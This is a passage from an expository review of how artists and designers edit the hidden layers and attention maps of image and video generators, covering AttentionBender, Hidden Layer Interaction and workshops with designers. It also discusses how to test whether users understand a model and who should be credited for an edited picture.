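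Cole and Grierson (2026) studied such edits more systematically in *AttentionBender*, using Wan 2.1, a video model with 30 transformer blocks. They edited the model's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each position in a frame draws on each word of the prompt. They made 4,560 videos from five prompts, with three random seeds per prompt, and compared the edited videos with unedited ones.

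| Edit to the maps | Typical result |
| --- | --- |
| Shift | The main content moves the same way, but often smears or breaks up |
| Enlarge by 4% | The subject grows slightly; larger factors distort it |
| Flip vertically | Distorted fragments, but no upside-down scene |
| Blur | Less surface texture in a similar composition |
| Edit the map of one word only | Often almost no change |
| Edit only the first three of ten steps | Larger changes in layout than in the last three steps |
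| Edit only six neighbouring blocks | Weaker changes than in all 30; blocks 13–18 have the most effect |

Cole and Grierson infer from the failed flip that cross-attention roughly determines where content goes, while other parts of the model determine what it looks like and which way up it is. The arithmetic of attention supports part of this. At position p, cross-attention adds

A(p, word 1) · v₁ + A(p, word 2) · v₂ + …

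where A is the map and each v holds the content of one word. Flipping A sends the content of "horse" to a mirrored position, but it's the same content, and nothing in it asks for an upside-down horse. The missing upside-down horse is therefore weak evidence that later layers corrected the edit. In other videos the sky stayed above the ground, which is better evidence, because the prompt can have separate words for things at different heights.

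Cole and Grierson also call the model's tendency to produce coherent pictures despite the edits "self-healing". As in language models, an edit's small effect doesn't prove that anything compensated for it. They suggest that the text encoder has already spread a word's meaning to other parts of the prompt, so editing one word's map would leave much of that meaning in place.

*Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026) extended the tool to the other parts of each block and made it fast enough to edit a video while the model generates it, at about 15 frames per second. In this version, turning down the words "purple tulip" in the prompt "a purple tulip flower" changed the flower's colour but kept the composition. This edit had more effect than the earlier edits to single words, possibly because it reduced the words' contribution, whereas the earlier ones mostly moved or filtered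 the words' maps.

Adding noise to early layers disrupted coarse shapes, while adding the same noise to late layers disrupted fine details. Grid size can't explain the difference because, unlike in StyleGAN2, the grid in this model doesn't grow from block to block.

In live video, activations stored before an edit can also weaken or override it. To save time, the model stores some of its activations for frames it has already made and uses them to generate the next ones. If someone moves a slider mid-video, the stored activations don't reflect the change. Cole and colleagues added buttons to clear or disable this memory, but using them limits how long the video stays coherent.

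### Hidden Layer Interaction

Designers have also explored editing as an alternative to writing prompts. *Hidden Layer Interaction* (Grabe and Zhu, 2023) imagines an interface in which a user opens one layer of an image generator and sees pictures of what its neurons respond to, from edges and textures to whole objects. The user then strengthens or weakens these features with controls like those for a photograph's exposure, which Grabe and Zhu call drawing with neurons. The paper is a design fiction, a way of thinking about a technology by imagining it, so it includes no prototype or user tests.

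Grabe and Zhu argue that existing tools only let people work on a model's input or output. Even *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, which changes the model's weights, has the user work on finished pictures. They expect that people who edit the layers directly would learn how an input turns into a picture step by step.

A later pictorial (a paper that relies mainly on images), also titled *Hidden Layer Interaction*, describes a working prototype based on a GAN trained to generate fashion images. In *Hidden Layers*, Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into an interactive installation, which they presented at a conference in Aarhus that August. The accompanying poster, *Interacting with the Neural Semantics of Image Synthesis*, shows users editing one area of a picture, combining neurons, and using activations to add texture. The Patch Explorer tool for diffusion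 models belongs to the same doctoral project, according to Grabe (2025).

The poster also shows why such an interface needs to simplify its controls. If every activation in a grid counts as a neuron, a layer with a 4 by 4 grid and 512 channels has 8,192 neurons, and one with a 128 by 128 grid and 128 channels has more than two million. Nobody can learn that many separate controls, so the interface has to group neurons by channel, by place or by the feature they produce.

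*Exploring the Hidden Layers of Image Synthesis through Material-Driven Design Workshops* (2026) reports on two workshops with fashion and textile practitioners. The researchers introduced participants to the technical properties of a model trained on fashion images and let them manipulate its hidden neurons. They did this because prompts force designers to put ideas about shape and material into words, which can constrain visual work.

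According to the paper, the workshops gave participants new ways of experiencing AI as a material and some access to processes that are usually hidden. The paper also suggests that thinking in terms of hidden layers might support "intuitive rather than interpretative control". The evidence is qualitative, so it can show that designers found the neurons meaningful to work with, but not how accurately they could predict an edit's effect.

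### Familiarity and tested understanding

Many of the people behind these projects claim that editing a model helps people understand it. Cole and colleagues write of "material intimacy", a feel for how particular layers and neurons shape the video. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier compare this to the knowledge craftspeople gain by working with their materials. In *Using Generative AI as an Artistic Material*, Broad (2024) argues that misusing a model can expose how it works. One of Broad's examples is *Neural Glitch*, for which the artist Mario Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or exchanged a network's trained weights.

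Abuzuraiq and Pasquier value explanations to the extent that they help artists get the results they want, and don't require a full account of the model. By that standard, familiarity may be enough, just as a potter can learn how a glaze behaves in the kiln without knowing its chemistry. But the claim that users learn what each layer does is stronger, and the evidence for it so far comes mostly from the tools' developers. Cole and Grierson based their findings on their own practice, and Cole and colleagues plan studies with other artists.

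*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross et al., 2021) measures people's understanding of a generator by how well they can adjust its controls to reproduce a target output. The scores distinguished models known to differ in how easy they are to interpret. They also corresponded to differences in people's own sense of understanding, which the researchers measured in several ways.

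This gives some support to the artists' approach, since a feeling of understanding can reflect real skill. But the test was designed to compare the controls that different models learn, not to check whether people know what happens inside a network. A person can also match a target picture by moving a slider back and forth, without being able to predict what the slider will do.

A stricter test would ask people to predict an edit's result. After an hour of practice, they could look at an unedited picture and a planned edit to one layer, then choose the result from four pictures. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Testing them on new pictures and on edit strengths they hadn't tried would show whether they had learned a general rule or only remembered a few examples.

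### When an edit misleads its user

Users can learn from uneven carry-over if they have a suitable comparison. Cole and Grierson's viewer shows each edited video alongside the unedited one, with the same edit applied to other prompts and seeds. This let Cole and Grierson see that shifting the maps usually moves the content in the same direction, whatever the subject, which a single surprising video would not have shown.

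Without such comparisons, users who see that an edit has little effect could easily conclude, wrongly, that the layer is unimportant. Stored frames may be masking the change, or a different transformation or denoising step might have worked.

Users who can predict an edit's effect may not know how the unedited model works, because the edit may push activations beyond their normal range. Artists can still use these predictions to make pictures.

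An interface could reduce this problem by showing the normal range of each activation next to its slider, so that users would know when they had gone beyond it. The interface could also let them repeat an edit with another transformation or at another step before they conclude that a layer doesn't matter.

### Who shapes the picture

Both the person and the trained weights shape an edited picture. In the church pictures, the person chose to add a door and roughly where to put it, and the weights supplied the details.

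It is often impossible to say how much of the picture came from the artist and how much from the model. The door needed both the artist's edit and a suitable building from the model, so the credit for it can't be divided, just as no particular share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

Grabe and Zhu describe editing hidden layers as stepping inside an "artificial co-creator". They argue that insight into a co-creator's actions helps people understand the decisions in a creative process. The term implies that the person doesn't determine everything and has to respond to what the model produces.

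*From Prompts to Patches* (2026), which provides a vocabulary for Hidden Layer Interaction, argues instead that treating AI systems as human-like "others", whom people address in ordinary language, makes it harder for designers to reach the mechanics inside. For example, if we say that the model refused to put a door in the sky, we may start looking for its reasons instead of examining the sky channels that the edit left unchanged.

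*Into the Hidden Layers* (2026), a workshop at the ACM Creativity and Cognition Conference, likewise proposes treating hidden layers as a material that people can manipulate directly. This fits the experience of bending a model, which, like wood, is easier to change in some ways than in others. People can learn to work with that without supposing that the model has intentions.

Unlike the grain of wood, a generator's tendencies come from other people's pictures, and calling the generator a material or a tool can hide those people's contribution. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier note that many artists refuse to use generative models because developers trained them on the work of artists who received no credit. Aldegheri and colleagues tried to avoid such data but still relied on CLIP because they knew of no alternative.

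Co-creation can be a useful description if it means only that both the person and the model affect the result, which doesn't make the model an author. Authorship usually also involves intending something and taking responsibility for it, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a layer does either when it fits a door to a wall. Besides making the edit, the artist chooses the model, sometimes trains it, and selects a few results from many.

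Some artists and designers make the model's contribution their subject. In January 2026, participants in *Latent Vandalism*, a workshop at the Cologne design school KISD, deliberately damaged image generators to investigate the assumptions built into them. Cole and Grierson took a similar approach. Their prompt for a romantic kiss produced a generic film scene with a man and a woman. As they blurred the attention maps more strongly, the faces lost detail and individuality, but the pose and subtle signs of gender remained. Although the artists chose to degrade the scene, the features that lasted longest came from what the model had learned.
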